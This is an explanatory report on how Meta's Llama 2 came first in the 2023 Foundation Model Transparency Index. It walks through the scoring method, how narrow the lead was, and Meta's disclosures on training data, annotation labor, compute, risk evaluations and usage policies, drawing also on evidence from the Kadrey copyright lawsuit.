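# Llama 2's first place in the October 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index

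## How was Llama 2 scored, and how did Meta respond?

Llama 2 is a large language model that Meta released in July 2023. Anyone who accepts Meta's license can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run or modify the model on their own hardware. Meta did not release the training data. In a later filing with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Meta (2024) described openness as a separate decision for each component of a model. The company published weights, documentation and a usage policy, but it considered training datasets riskier to share, partly for privacy reasons.

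On October 18, 2023, a team from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, with co-authors at MIT and Princeton, published a ranking of ten companies that develop foundation models such as Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. These are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored each company by how many of 100 yes-or-no questions it passed. The questions covered what the company had publicly disclosed about its model and practices. Meta, which was scored on Llama 2, came first with 54.

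The researchers wanted to record how much developers disclosed in 2023 and push them to disclose more. They feared a repeat of social media, where companies had revealed little about how they moderated content or shared user data, and harm followed. They also saw disclosure shrinking. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for instance, left out the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how its dataset was built. They borrowed the format from the social sciences, where composite indexes are common. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries this way, and Ranking Digital Rights' Corporate Accountability Index ranks companies. Such a ranking has more influence when it is repeated, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition, with revised questions and 13 companies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 paper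 in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in February 2025 as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

### The scoring procedure

Each of the 100 questions is an indicator, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. A developer gets one point for each indicator if it discloses the information and zero if it does not. The indicators fall into three domains: upstream (32 indicators) covers the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor and computing power; model (33) covers the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and downstream (35) covers its distribution and use. The domains are divided into 23 subdomains, such as Data, Compute and Impact.

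Bommasani and colleagues chose the ten companies from a much larger field; a British regulator had counted more than 50 organizations building foundation models by September 2023. They looked for influential, established companies that differed in size, in the kind of model they built and in how they released it. They scored one flagship model from each company, the one they judged most prominent or most capable, which for Meta was Llama 2. For Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models and finished second, they chose BLOOMZ, built by BigScience, a year-long open collaboration led by Hugging Face.

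Some downstream indicators concern a distribution channel, a service through which people obtain or use a model. Meta had named Microsoft its preferred partner for Llama 2, so the researchers treated Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as the model's main channel. To check whether Llama 2 came with terms of service, they read Azure's.

The researchers used only information that the developers themselves had made public by September 15, 2023. They searched company websites and ran a fixed set of Google searches for each company. Customers and governments may have known more, but information that was not public did not count toward the score. Kevin Klyman, one of the two lead authors, defended this rule in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the announcement by the Stanford institute that houses the center. He argued that if such a thorough search found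 nothing on an indicator, the company had not been transparent about it.

To earn a point, a developer had to state the information explicitly in its documentation or point explicitly to a document that did. Vague statements and unlinked external documents did not count. A developer that plainly said it did *not* do something, such as offer users a way to give feedback, generally got the point, because the index scored disclosure rather than the quality of the conduct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that pays its data workers one cent an hour and says so. It gets the point for wages, while a company that pays $20 an hour but does not disclose it gets none.

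The researchers say they scored all ten companies generously, which makes Llama 2's 54 a lenient score. They usually rounded up when a developer deserved about half a point, and they read ambiguous documents in the developer's favor. They acknowledge that some scores may be higher than the documentation warrants.

Two researchers scored every developer on every indicator independently, each recording a 0 or a 1, the source and a written justification. Over the 1,000 combinations of indicator and developer they agreed 85.2% of the time. Raw agreement flatters any two scorers, since they will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

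κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two scorers' kappa was 0.67, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, that counts as "substantial" agreement. Together with the raw agreement rate, it implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the combinations. The scorers disagreed on about 148 combinations, or some 15 per developer, usually because one had missed a document or had read an indicator differently. They settled these disagreements by discussion.

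The researchers then sent each company its 100 scores, with the sources and justifications, and allowed two business weeks for objections. A company could cite only what had been public on September 15, so it could not gain points by publishing something new. All ten companies replied, and eight contested specific scores, 8.75 each on average. Most of these challenges failed, and the average net gain was 1.25 points. Often the dispute was about what an indicator meant, and the researchers clarified the definition or the justification instead of changing the score. They checked all the scores once more before publication.

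### The ranking and its margins

The final scores from Bommasani and colleagues, by domain, were as follows.

| Developer | Flagship model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
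| Google | PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Mean | | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |

Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI were the three open-weight developers in the group, meaning the public could download the weights of their flagship models. The researchers call such developers "open" whether or not they also release training data. Of the three, only Meta did not release its training data.

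Llama 2 had the highest score in only one domain, the model itself. It trailed Hugging Face's BLOOMZ by 7 points in the upstream domain, which covers how a model is built, but led by 6 in the model domain and 2 downstream, so it finished one point ahead. It finished 6 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly because of a 7-point lead upstream. It also led GPT-4 by 2 in the model domain but trailed by 3 downstream. Without the upstream indicators, GPT-4 would have come first, with 41 points to Llama 2's 40.

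This mixture was unusual. The researchers counted how many of the 100 indicators each pair of companies had received the same score on. Every other developer matched at least one company on 80 or more, but Meta's closest match was Google, at 78.

Llama 2's one-point lead over BLOOMZ is too small to mean much. Meta and Hugging Face, BLOOMZ's developer, both contested scores, and companies that did so gained an average of 1.25 points, more than the lead. The researchers have not published the changes for each company, so it is unknown whether Llama 2 was ahead before the objections. The two scorers also initially disagreed on about 15 scores per developer, and a different decision on any one of them could have closed the gap. The paper is inconsistent about one of BLOOMZ's points. Its grid of scores gives BLOOMZ a point for disclosing its copyright mitigations, but its text lists that indicator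 among those on which nobody scored. The text is probably wrong, since BLOOMZ's upstream total of 21 includes the point. Without it, BLOOMZ would have 52 points instead of 53.

The size of Llama 2's lead also depends on how the points are combined. Bommasani and colleagues published each developer's average across 13 of the larger subdomains, weighting each subdomain equally. On that measure Llama 2 has 57%, BLOOMZ 52% and GPT-4 47%, so Llama 2 still leads BLOOMZ, but by a wider margin. The average omits ten smaller subdomains, including one on access to training data where BLOOMZ earned both points and Llama 2 earned neither.

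The authors declared ties to both leading entries, which may concern readers worried about bias because the margin was so small. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre took part in BigScience and co-wrote the paper on BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMZ derives. The scorers often cited that paper when marking BLOOMZ.

Meta and Hugging Face are best treated as level, but Meta's position near the top is much more secure. Llama 2 scored 17 points above the mean, in a field with a standard deviation of 14.2, and no plausible round of objections would have moved it into the middle group. *Stanford researchers issue AI transparency report, urge tech companies to reveal more* (Tong, 2023), a Reuters story from the day of release, reported 53 points for Llama 2, 47 for GPT-4 and 11 for Titan Text, each one point below the published total.

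First place was a modest distinction. For 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer met the standard, so a company that matched the best existing practice on each would have scored 82, 28 points more than Meta. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), says that no major developer was close to adequate transparency. "We shouldn't think of Meta as the goalpost," Bommasani told Stanford HAI, and suggested that companies aim for 80, 90 or even 100.

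### Meta's response

Meta responded to its score mostly in private. Bommasani and colleagues thank five Meta employees for engaging with the project, including Joelle Pineau, then the company's vice president for AI research, and Louis Martin, who co-wrote Meta's research paper on Llama 2, but add that this does not imply endorsement of the index. Meta was one of the eight companies that contested scores; only AI21 Labs and Google did not, according to Lazzaro (2023) in the Fortune newsletter *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*. The researchers had promised to keep the correspondence confidential, and Bommasani declined to discuss individual companies with Fortune, so there is no public record of which points Meta disputed, how many, or whether it won any of them. The figure of 8.75 is an average over eight companies, not Meta's own number.

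The researchers also encouraged every company to publish a written response. Meta declined to comment for Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), published six days after the release. A spokesperson for Amazon, which came last, objected that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it was too early to judge its transparency. OpenAI did not reply to Axios. Neither Lazzaro's newsletter nor Stanford's announcement contains a statement from Meta about the result, and the company's refusal to comment doesn't show whether it thought its score was fair.

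In its 48-page NTIA filing of March 2024, five months after the ranking, Meta argued at length for releasing model weights and cited two other publications from the same Stanford center, but did not mention the index. It called transparency essential to developing foundation models responsibly, and pointed to the research paper and model card (a short standardized description of a model) that it had published alongside Llama 2's weights. It also asked the government not to require developers to open their training datasets to third parties.

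## What did Meta disclose about the data, labor and compute behind Llama 2?

Llama 2 earned 14 of the 32 upstream points, behind BLOOMZ with 21 and Stable Diffusion 2 with 16. The main public account of how Meta built the model is its research paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023). The paper describes the training process at length and includes a model card. It gives much less detail about where the training text came from or who the human annotators were, and the scores from Bommasani and colleagues reflect this.

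| Subdomain | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ | Points Llama 2 earned | Points Llama 2 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Size, curation, augmentation, harmful-data filtering | Sources, creators, source selection, copyright status, license, personal information |
| Data Labor | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | Use of human labor, instructions | Employer, location, wages, labor protections, third-party partners |
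| Data Access | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None | Ability to query the data, direct access |
| Compute | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 | Duration, hardware owner, energy, carbon | Total compute, hardware, wider environmental impact |
| Methods | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Training stages, objectives, additional dependencies | Core software frameworks |
| Data Mitigations | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Privacy | Copyright |

BLOOMZ received 11 upstream points that Llama 2 missed, eight of which concern where the data came from, who worked on it, or whether outsiders can access it. Llama 2 received four points that BLOOMZ missed, all in Compute.

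### Training data

To earn the index's point for data size, a developer only had to disclose a number. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

Meta disclosed that it cleaned the data more thoroughly than it had for the first LLaMA and left out certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. It also drew more heavily on the most factual sources, to reduce false statements. Six of the ten developers earned the curation point. Context distillation, a technique described in the Llama 2 paper, seems to fit the augmentation indicator. Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt and collected the model's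 safer answers. It then trained the model on those answers without the instruction.

Llama 2 also earned the point for harmful-data filtering, although Meta did very little of it. This fits the index's practice of scoring disclosure rather than conduct. Touvron and colleagues say that Meta did no filtering beyond the excluded sites because a model that has seen hateful text can be more useful for detecting it, and because heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They ran an automatic classifier on a 10% sample of the data and found that about 0.2% of documents were more likely than not to be toxic.

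The six missing points concern the origin and legal status of the text. Touvron and colleagues call it "a new mix of publicly available online data" and say that none of it came from Meta's products or services. They don't name the sources it came from or the sites Meta excluded.

Meta had been more specific five months earlier. In its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA, it named the sources of the books in the training data, according to the law firm Skadden's *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023). They were Project Gutenberg, an online archive of about 70,000 out-of-copyright books, and Books3, a section of a public dataset called the Pile. Three authors, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden, sued Meta for using their copyrighted books to train that model.

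The Llama 2 paper reports that about 90% of the training text was in English, and that "he" and related pronouns appeared in 51% of documents, compared with 28% for "she" and related pronouns. These figures don't show who wrote the documents, and no developer earned the point for data creators. No developer earned the points for copyright status, license or personal information either.

Llama 2 earned no points for data sources or source selection, where only BLOOMZ scored. It also missed both points for access to the data, which BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 earned. It earned the Data Mitigations point for privacy. Touvron and colleagues mention the excluded sites, a standard privacy and legal review of each dataset, and a decision not to use Meta's user data.

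### Evidence from the copyright lawsuit

The lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, later made public much of what the Llama 2 paper had left out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gathers text from websites, supplied about two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2. The rest came from sources including Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub, an archive of scientific papers, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, Project Gutenberg and Books3. Neither side disputed this list. The court gave one description for both models, so the exact shares for Llama 2 remain unclear.

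Books3 contained all the books at issue from the 13 authors who were by then suing Meta. The phrase "publicly available" was accurate in that anyone could download the data, but readers could not tell from it that some of the text was under copyright.

Meta had already admitted that a dataset used to train Llama 2 included text from one or more published, commercially available books, an admission quoted in the court's *Discovery Order* (2024). Meta still formally denied that the dataset included "copyrighted books." It argued that it could not tell what the registrations covered because it had not seen the copies deposited with the US Copyright Office. The judge rejected this argument because modern books are copyrighted automatically, without registration, and ordered Meta to answer properly.

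Meta's revised answers did not satisfy the judge either. In the *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 366* (2025), the judge found Meta's admission to "text from" a book too vague, because it could mean a single word or nearly the whole work. Meta replied that it had not trained any Llama model on the entirety of the plaintiffs' books. The three orders do not establish how much of each book went into Llama 2.

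The case also produced evidence about Library Genesis (LibGen), an online library of pirated books and papers. Meta first downloaded it in October 2022 and decided in spring 2023 to use its books as training data. Readers can learn little about Llama 2 from this evidence, because the court did not list LibGen among the sources for Llama 1 and 2 or specify which later models used it.

By December 2024 Meta said it had disclosed to the plaintiffs all the datasets it used for Llama 1, 2 and 3. It could evidently compile such a list but chose not to publish one with Llama 2. Its reason is not on record. The plaintiffs asked for documents about why Meta had stopped naming the databases behind its more recent Llama models, and suggested it wanted to hide pirated books. Meta called this speculation. The court refused the request because Meta's decision to stop naming the databases was not in itself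 relevant to the case.

In June 2025 Meta defeated the claim that training on the books infringed copyright. The judge found that the plaintiffs had presented no evidence that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books. The ruling covered only those 13 authors, and the judge stressed that it did not make Meta's use of copyrighted text lawful in general.

### Data labor

Llama 2 and BLOOMZ were the only models to earn the point for disclosing the use of human labor. After pretraining, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 into a chat model using two kinds of annotation. For the first, annotators wrote both a prompt and a good answer to it. Touvron and colleagues report 27,540 of these examples. They set aside millions of examples from outside datasets after finding that fewer, better examples worked well.

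The second kind was much larger. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure." Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in weekly batches. They make up nearly half of the 2.9 million comparisons listed in the paper, and the rest came from public datasets.

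Llama 2 earned the point for instructions because Meta disclosed similar detail about what it told annotators. Meta asked them to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first when these aims conflicted. The guidelines list content to avoid, such as anything that promotes crime or abuse. The paper also describes the hiring process, which had four tests. One test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, in which candidates ranked answers and wrote their own. To pass, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.

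Touvron and colleagues describe the annotation work in detail but reveal almost nothing about the workers' conditions. They do not disclose wages or where the annotators lived. They observe that the choice of annotation platform and vendor can markedly affect the model's performance, but they do not name any vendors. Llama 2 therefore missed the points for employer, location, wages, labor protections and third-party partners.

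Most of the industry also disclosed little about data labor. The average score in that category was 17%, compared with 29% for Llama 2. BLOOMZ scored 86%, a difference Bommasani and colleagues attribute to the volunteers who provided its data. Disclosing who did the work and what they earned is presumably easier for an open project staffed by volunteers than for a company that buys annotation from contractors, which makes BLOOMZ an awkward benchmark for Meta on wages. However, Anthropic did earn the point for wages, and OpenAI was the only developer to earn the point for labor protections.

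### Training methods

Llama 2 scored better on disclosure of how Meta used those annotations. Touvron and colleagues describe three main stages, in which Meta pretrained the model on the 2 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on written examples, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward the answers people prefer.

The last stage depends on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the annotators' choices. Meta trained two, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each learned by minimizing this quantity for every comparison:

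loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer to prompt x, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The margin m is larger when the annotator had a strong preference, so the chosen answer then needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. Meta then trained the chat model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. The penalty discourages answers that score well with the reward model but people would rate poorly.

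This is enough for another team to understand the procedure, and Llama 2 earned the points for training stages and objectives. It also earned the point for additional dependencies but missed the one for core frameworks, the software used to build the model. The model card mentions only "custom training libraries" and does not name them.

### Compute

Llama 2 tied with Stable Diffusion 2 for the highest Compute score, and it was the only model of the ten to earn the point for energy. Meta reported that pretraining took 3.3 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. According to the model card, training ran between January and July 2023. Meta pretrained the model on its own Research Super Cluster and production clusters, but did some fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation on an unnamed outside cloud service. Touvron and colleagues estimate emissions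 of 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, all of which they say Meta offset.

Llama 2 missed three points, including the one for hardware, probably because the paper identifies the processor, Nvidia's A100, but not how many Meta used. Readers can't work out the number from GPU-hours alone, because the largest model's 1.72 million could mean 1,000 processors running for about 72 days or 4,000 running for about 18.

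Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out networking equipment, other server power and data-center cooling, and that manufacturing the hardware would add to the footprint, but they do not estimate these effects. No developer earned the point for wider environmental impact, even though researchers had studied the footprint of BLOOM, the parent model of BLOOMZ, in unusual depth. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had disclosed the additional impact of turning BLOOM into BLOOMZ, and warn that documentation can fail to keep up when a developer modifies a model.

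The remaining point was for total training compute, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. No developer earned this one either. For Llama 2, anyone can estimate the figure from two numbers that Meta did publish. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (the model's weights) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, this gives:

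6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The GPU-hours provide a check on the compute total. The 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours, or about 6.2 billion GPU-seconds, so each processor must have averaged about 136 trillion operations per second. That is 43% of an A100's maximum of 312 trillion in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. This rate is realistic for a large training run, since processors spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If every processor had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is an upper bound.

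The same check works for the other sizes. In the table below, the GPU-hours and emissions are from Touvron and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Parameters | GPU-hours | Estimated FLOP | Trillion FLOP per second per GPU | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 184,320 | 0.8 × 10²³ | 127 | 74 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 368,640 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 118 | 147 | 62 |
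| 34 billion (not released) | 1,038,336 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 109 | 363 | 154 |
| 70 billion | 1,720,320 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 136 | 688 | 291 |
| Total | 3,311,616 | 14.9 × 10²³ | 125 | 1,273 | 539 |

The estimates cover only pretraining, not fine-tuning or any experiments and failed runs left out of the GPU-hours. They are still fairly precise. The index requires only one significant figure for a separate indicator, the compute needed to run a model, and the calculation above easily provides that for training. Llama 2 got no point, however, because developers had to state the information explicitly. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that no company had, since several had published enough for an estimate or an upper bound.

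The scorers may have been more lenient about energy than about compute. The paper's carbon table lists GPU-hours and watts per processor but no energy total, so a reader has to multiply the two to get the 1,273 megawatt-hours shown above. If the scorers relied on that table, they gave credit for an energy figure that readers had to calculate, but did not do the same for compute. Without the energy point, Llama 2 would have tied with BLOOMZ for first place.

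## What did Meta disclose about the model, its risks and its use?

Meta scored best on disclosures about Llama 2 itself, with 22 of 33 points, and scored 18 of 35 on disclosures about the model's distribution and use.

### The model and its capabilities

Bommasani and colleagues divide the model domain into eight subdomains.

| Subdomain | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 | Points Llama 2 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
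| Model Basics | 6 of 6 | 6 | 3 | None |
| Model Access | 3 of 3 | 3 | 2 | None |
| Capabilities | 3 of 5 | 4 | 5 | Description, third-party evaluation |
| Limitations | 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Demonstration |
| Risks | 4 of 7 | 0 | 4 | Evaluation of intentional harm, reproducibility of that evaluation, third-party evaluation |
| Model Mitigations | 3 of 5 | 0 | 3 | Reproducibility of the evaluation, third-party evaluation |
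| Trustworthiness | 0 of 2 | 0 | 1 | Evaluation, reproducibility of the evaluation |
| Inference | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 | Compute needed to run the model |
| Total | 22 of 33 | 16 | 20 | |

Llama 2 and BLOOMZ were the only models with full marks on Model Basics. Those six points cover a model's inputs and outputs, its components, size and architecture, and whether the developer gathers the key facts in one document, such as a model card. No other model earned the point for size. Llama 2 also got full marks on Model Access because Meta released its weights. Only the three open-weight developers earned the point for giving outsiders full access. Llama 2 and BLOOMZ were also the only models to earn the point for inference duration, the time a model takes to finish a specified task on specified hardware.

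Meta demonstrated Llama 2's capabilities and published evaluations that outsiders could reproduce, but it did not receive the point for describing those capabilities. Every other developer earned that point, which Bommasani and colleagues consider one of the most generously awarded in the domain. Their discussion of the results does not explain why Meta didn't. One possible reason is that the description indicators require a non-technical account, and Meta presented Llama 2's abilities largely through benchmark scores. Meta apparently thought it had covered the subject, because its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a manual for developers building products on Llama 2, refers readers to the research paper and model card for information on the model's capabilities and limitations. The scorers did give Meta the point for describing limitations.

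The index gave two trustworthiness points for rigorous tests of qualities such as robustness, hallucination and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Cohere and AI21 Labs earned both by using HELM, a benchmark from the same Stanford center that produced the index. Meta earned neither point for Llama 2, though its guide recommends HELM to developers.

### Risks and safety measures

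The index distinguishes unintentional harm, such as bias and toxic language, from intentional harm, such as fraud and disinformation. Meta earned points for describing and demonstrating Llama 2's risks, evaluating unintentional harm, and making that evaluation reproducible. The safety chapter of the Llama 2 paper contains examples of each.

Touvron and colleagues group the risks into three categories: criminal activities such as terrorism and theft, hateful or harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. They also print an example in which an early version of the chat model, asked for a scam email seeking $10,000, wrote a convincing plea from a stranded robbery victim. Only Llama 2 and GPT-4 earned the index's point for demonstrating risks.

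To evaluate unintentional harm, Meta ran three existing benchmarks on the pretrained models, before any safety training. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ToxiGen tests how often it produces toxic language about different groups. BOLD tests whether the sentiment of its text varies with the race, religion or gender in the prompt. Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its predecessor on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen as follows.

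| Model | Truthful and informative answers, TruthfulQA (higher is better) | Toxic outputs, ToxiGen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7 billion parameters | 27.4% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 33.3% | 21.3% |
| Llama 1, 13 billion | 41.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 41.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 48.7% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 50.2% | 24.6% |

Two of these three Llama 2 models produced more toxic text than their closest predecessors, and Meta suspected this was because it had chosen not to filter the training data aggressively. It warned developers to add safety measures before deploying the pretrained models. Meta and Google were the only developers to earn the two points for evaluating unintentional harm. Meta probably earned the reproducibility point because it used established benchmarks and disclosed its settings for generating text.

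Llama 2 also earned three points for mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce risks. Meta had annotators write prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and then write a safe answer to each. The prompts used tricks such as role playing, false premises and deliberate misspellings. After a few thousand of these examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper shows the effect with the scam email, which the final model refused to write.

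Touvron and colleagues report two tests of this training. In the first, they compared two versions of the model, only one of which had seen hostile prompts during reinforcement learning. They found that the version trained on hostile prompts gave safer answers and was about as helpful. In the second, they trained six versions with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. The versions with more safety data handled risky prompts better.

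In both tests, Meta graded the answers with the same kind of reward models it used in training. This weakens the results, because a higher safety score partly shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. Outsiders would need Meta's reward models and test prompts to repeat the tests exactly. No developer earned the point for reproducible mitigation tests or the point for third-party tests.

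Llama 2 also did not get the point for evaluating intentional harm, and neither did any other model. Meta's annotators tried to provoke answers that would help criminals, but Bommasani and colleagues found that no developer had shared enough about such evaluations. Meta went further with Code Llama, a programming model it built from Llama 2. Meta says it asked cybersecurity and malware experts whether Code Llama could help unskilled attackers write malware. This is the kind of test the indicator covers, but the index scored Llama 2, not Code Llama.

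The remaining risk point was for third-party evaluation. GPT-4, Claude 2, Command and Jurassic-2 received it, but Llama 2 did not. Although anyone could download Llama 2 and test its risks, the point depends on whether outsiders have actually evaluated them.

Llama 2 finished one point ahead of BLOOMZ because of the Risks and Mitigations subdomains, where it earned seven points and BLOOMZ earned none. Without those subdomains, BLOOMZ would have led by 53 to 47. GPT-4 also earned seven points in them, so they did not affect the gap between it and Llama 2. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group that had contributed to BLOOMZ, disputes whether writing about possible harms counts as transparency.

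### Distribution, documentation and policies

Llama 2's downstream scores were close to those of BLOOMZ. The two models received the same score on 31 of the 35 indicators.

| Subdomain | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 | Points Llama 2 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 5 of 7 | 5 | 4 | How the developer decides on release, detection of machine-generated content |
| Usage Policy | 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 | Enforcement, justification, appeals |
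| Model Behavior Policy | 0 of 3 | 0 | 2 | Permitted behavior, enforcement, relation to the usage policy |
| User Interface | 2 of 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| User Data Protection | 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Outside access to usage data |
| Model Updates | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Feedback | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 | Summary of feedback, government inquiries |
| Impact | 1 of 7 | 1 | 1 | Monitoring, market sectors, individuals, usage reports, geography, redress |
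| Downstream Documentation | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Total | 18 of 35 | 16 | 21 | |

Meta earned points for disclosing its license, how it released the model, and its distribution channels. It missed the point for disclosing how it decides whether to release a model, which only Hugging Face earned. It also missed the point for providing a way to detect the model's output. Only Stability AI earned that one, and its model generates images. EleutherAI objects that nobody has a reliable detector for text, and worries that the question will encourage developers to oversell bad ones.

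The *Responsible Use Guide* was Meta's main evidence for the point on responsible-use documentation, which BLOOMZ missed. The guide covers four stages: choosing a use, fine-tuning the model for it, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving users ways to report problems. Meta explains, for example, that a list of banned words is easy to build but may block legitimate medical questions, while a classifier that detects meaning works better but takes more effort. Meta also recommends telling users that they are talking to an AI system. Much of the guide is about what other companies should do, since Meta makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own products.

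Meta set out its rules for using Llama 2 in the license and an Acceptable Use Policy. It earned the points for disclosing who may use the model and for what, but not the three points for disclosing how it enforces the rules, whether it explains its decisions to users, and how users can appeal. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed use, but does not explain in the guide what happens after a report.

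EleutherAI argues that questions about justifications and appeals suit a hosted service, where the company can suspend an account, but make little sense for a model that people download under a license. Meta cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. It could still have disclosed how it investigates reports and when it would take legal action under the license, so it seems fair that Meta did not get the enforcement point.

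A model behavior policy sets out what the model should and should not do. Llama 2 scored zero here even though Meta had published much of its guidance to annotators on safe answers, so the scorers evidently did not accept training instructions as a policy for the finished model. A single policy would be hard to apply to Llama 2 because Meta encourages developers to write their own content policies and fine-tune the model to match, so different products built on it may behave differently.

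### Azure and Hugging Face Spaces

Llama 2's downstream score is harder to interpret because the scorers assessed Microsoft Azure's terms of service, which do not cover someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home. Azure customers also have to follow Meta's rules, because Meta's license governs use of the model, according to *Llama-2-7b*, Meta's Azure catalog entry for the smallest version. The scorers' choice did not affect the ranking, since all ten developers earned the terms-of-service point.

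The other choice concerns Llama 2's only Impact point, for disclosing how many applications depend on the model. Meta had not published a count, so the scorers relied on Hugging Face, which publicly lists the "Spaces" that use each model. Spaces are small web applications hosted on its platform, so the list leaves out products running elsewhere, including on Azure. The scorers gave all three open-weight developers the point on this basis. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they scored this indicator "quite generously" and that Spaces are a poor proxy for the number of applications. Under a stricter standard, Llama 2 would have scored no Impact points and 53 overall, still one ahead of BLOOMZ.

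### Monitoring downstream use

Impact was the lowest-scoring subdomain in the index, with an average of 11%. No developer earned points for disclosing the market sectors, individuals or regions its model affected, for publishing usage reports, or for offering users redress for harm. Five developers, including OpenAI and Google, earned the point for disclosing a way to monitor use, but none of the open-weight developers did.

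EleutherAI considers these questions unfair to open-weight models. It argues that Hugging Face, for example, cannot know how many people BLOOMZ affects or which industries use it. Monitoring downloaded copies, it says, would be very difficult, if not impossible, and doing so secretly would betray users' trust. The difficulty of monitoring also applies to Llama 2, since a downloaded copy doesn't have to send anything back to Meta.

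Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers who release a model's weights may no longer be able to monitor its use easily, but say they can still be fully transparent by stating what they do and do not monitor. They also suggest that companies that distribute a model could share information with its developer. In Meta's case, Microsoft could report how customers use Llama 2 on Azure.

The reply is convincing for the monitoring indicator, since Meta could have stated that it does not track downloaded copies, which would generally earn a point. It is less convincing for indicators that require numbers, such as how many people a model affects, because Meta could at best have estimated them. EleutherAI makes a related complaint about the questions on user data, arguing that researchers should not lose points for failing to anticipate and disclaim every possible criticism. That defense is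 reasonable for a volunteer project but weaker for a company that had just published a guide of more than 20 pages.

The dispute had little effect on Llama 2's position. Companies that host their own models can see far more about how people use them, yet they also scored nothing on sectors, individuals, geography and usage reports. Monitoring was the only Impact point that Llama 2 missed and at least one competitor earned. GPT-4 earned it but missed the point for applications, so the two models each scored one point on Impact.

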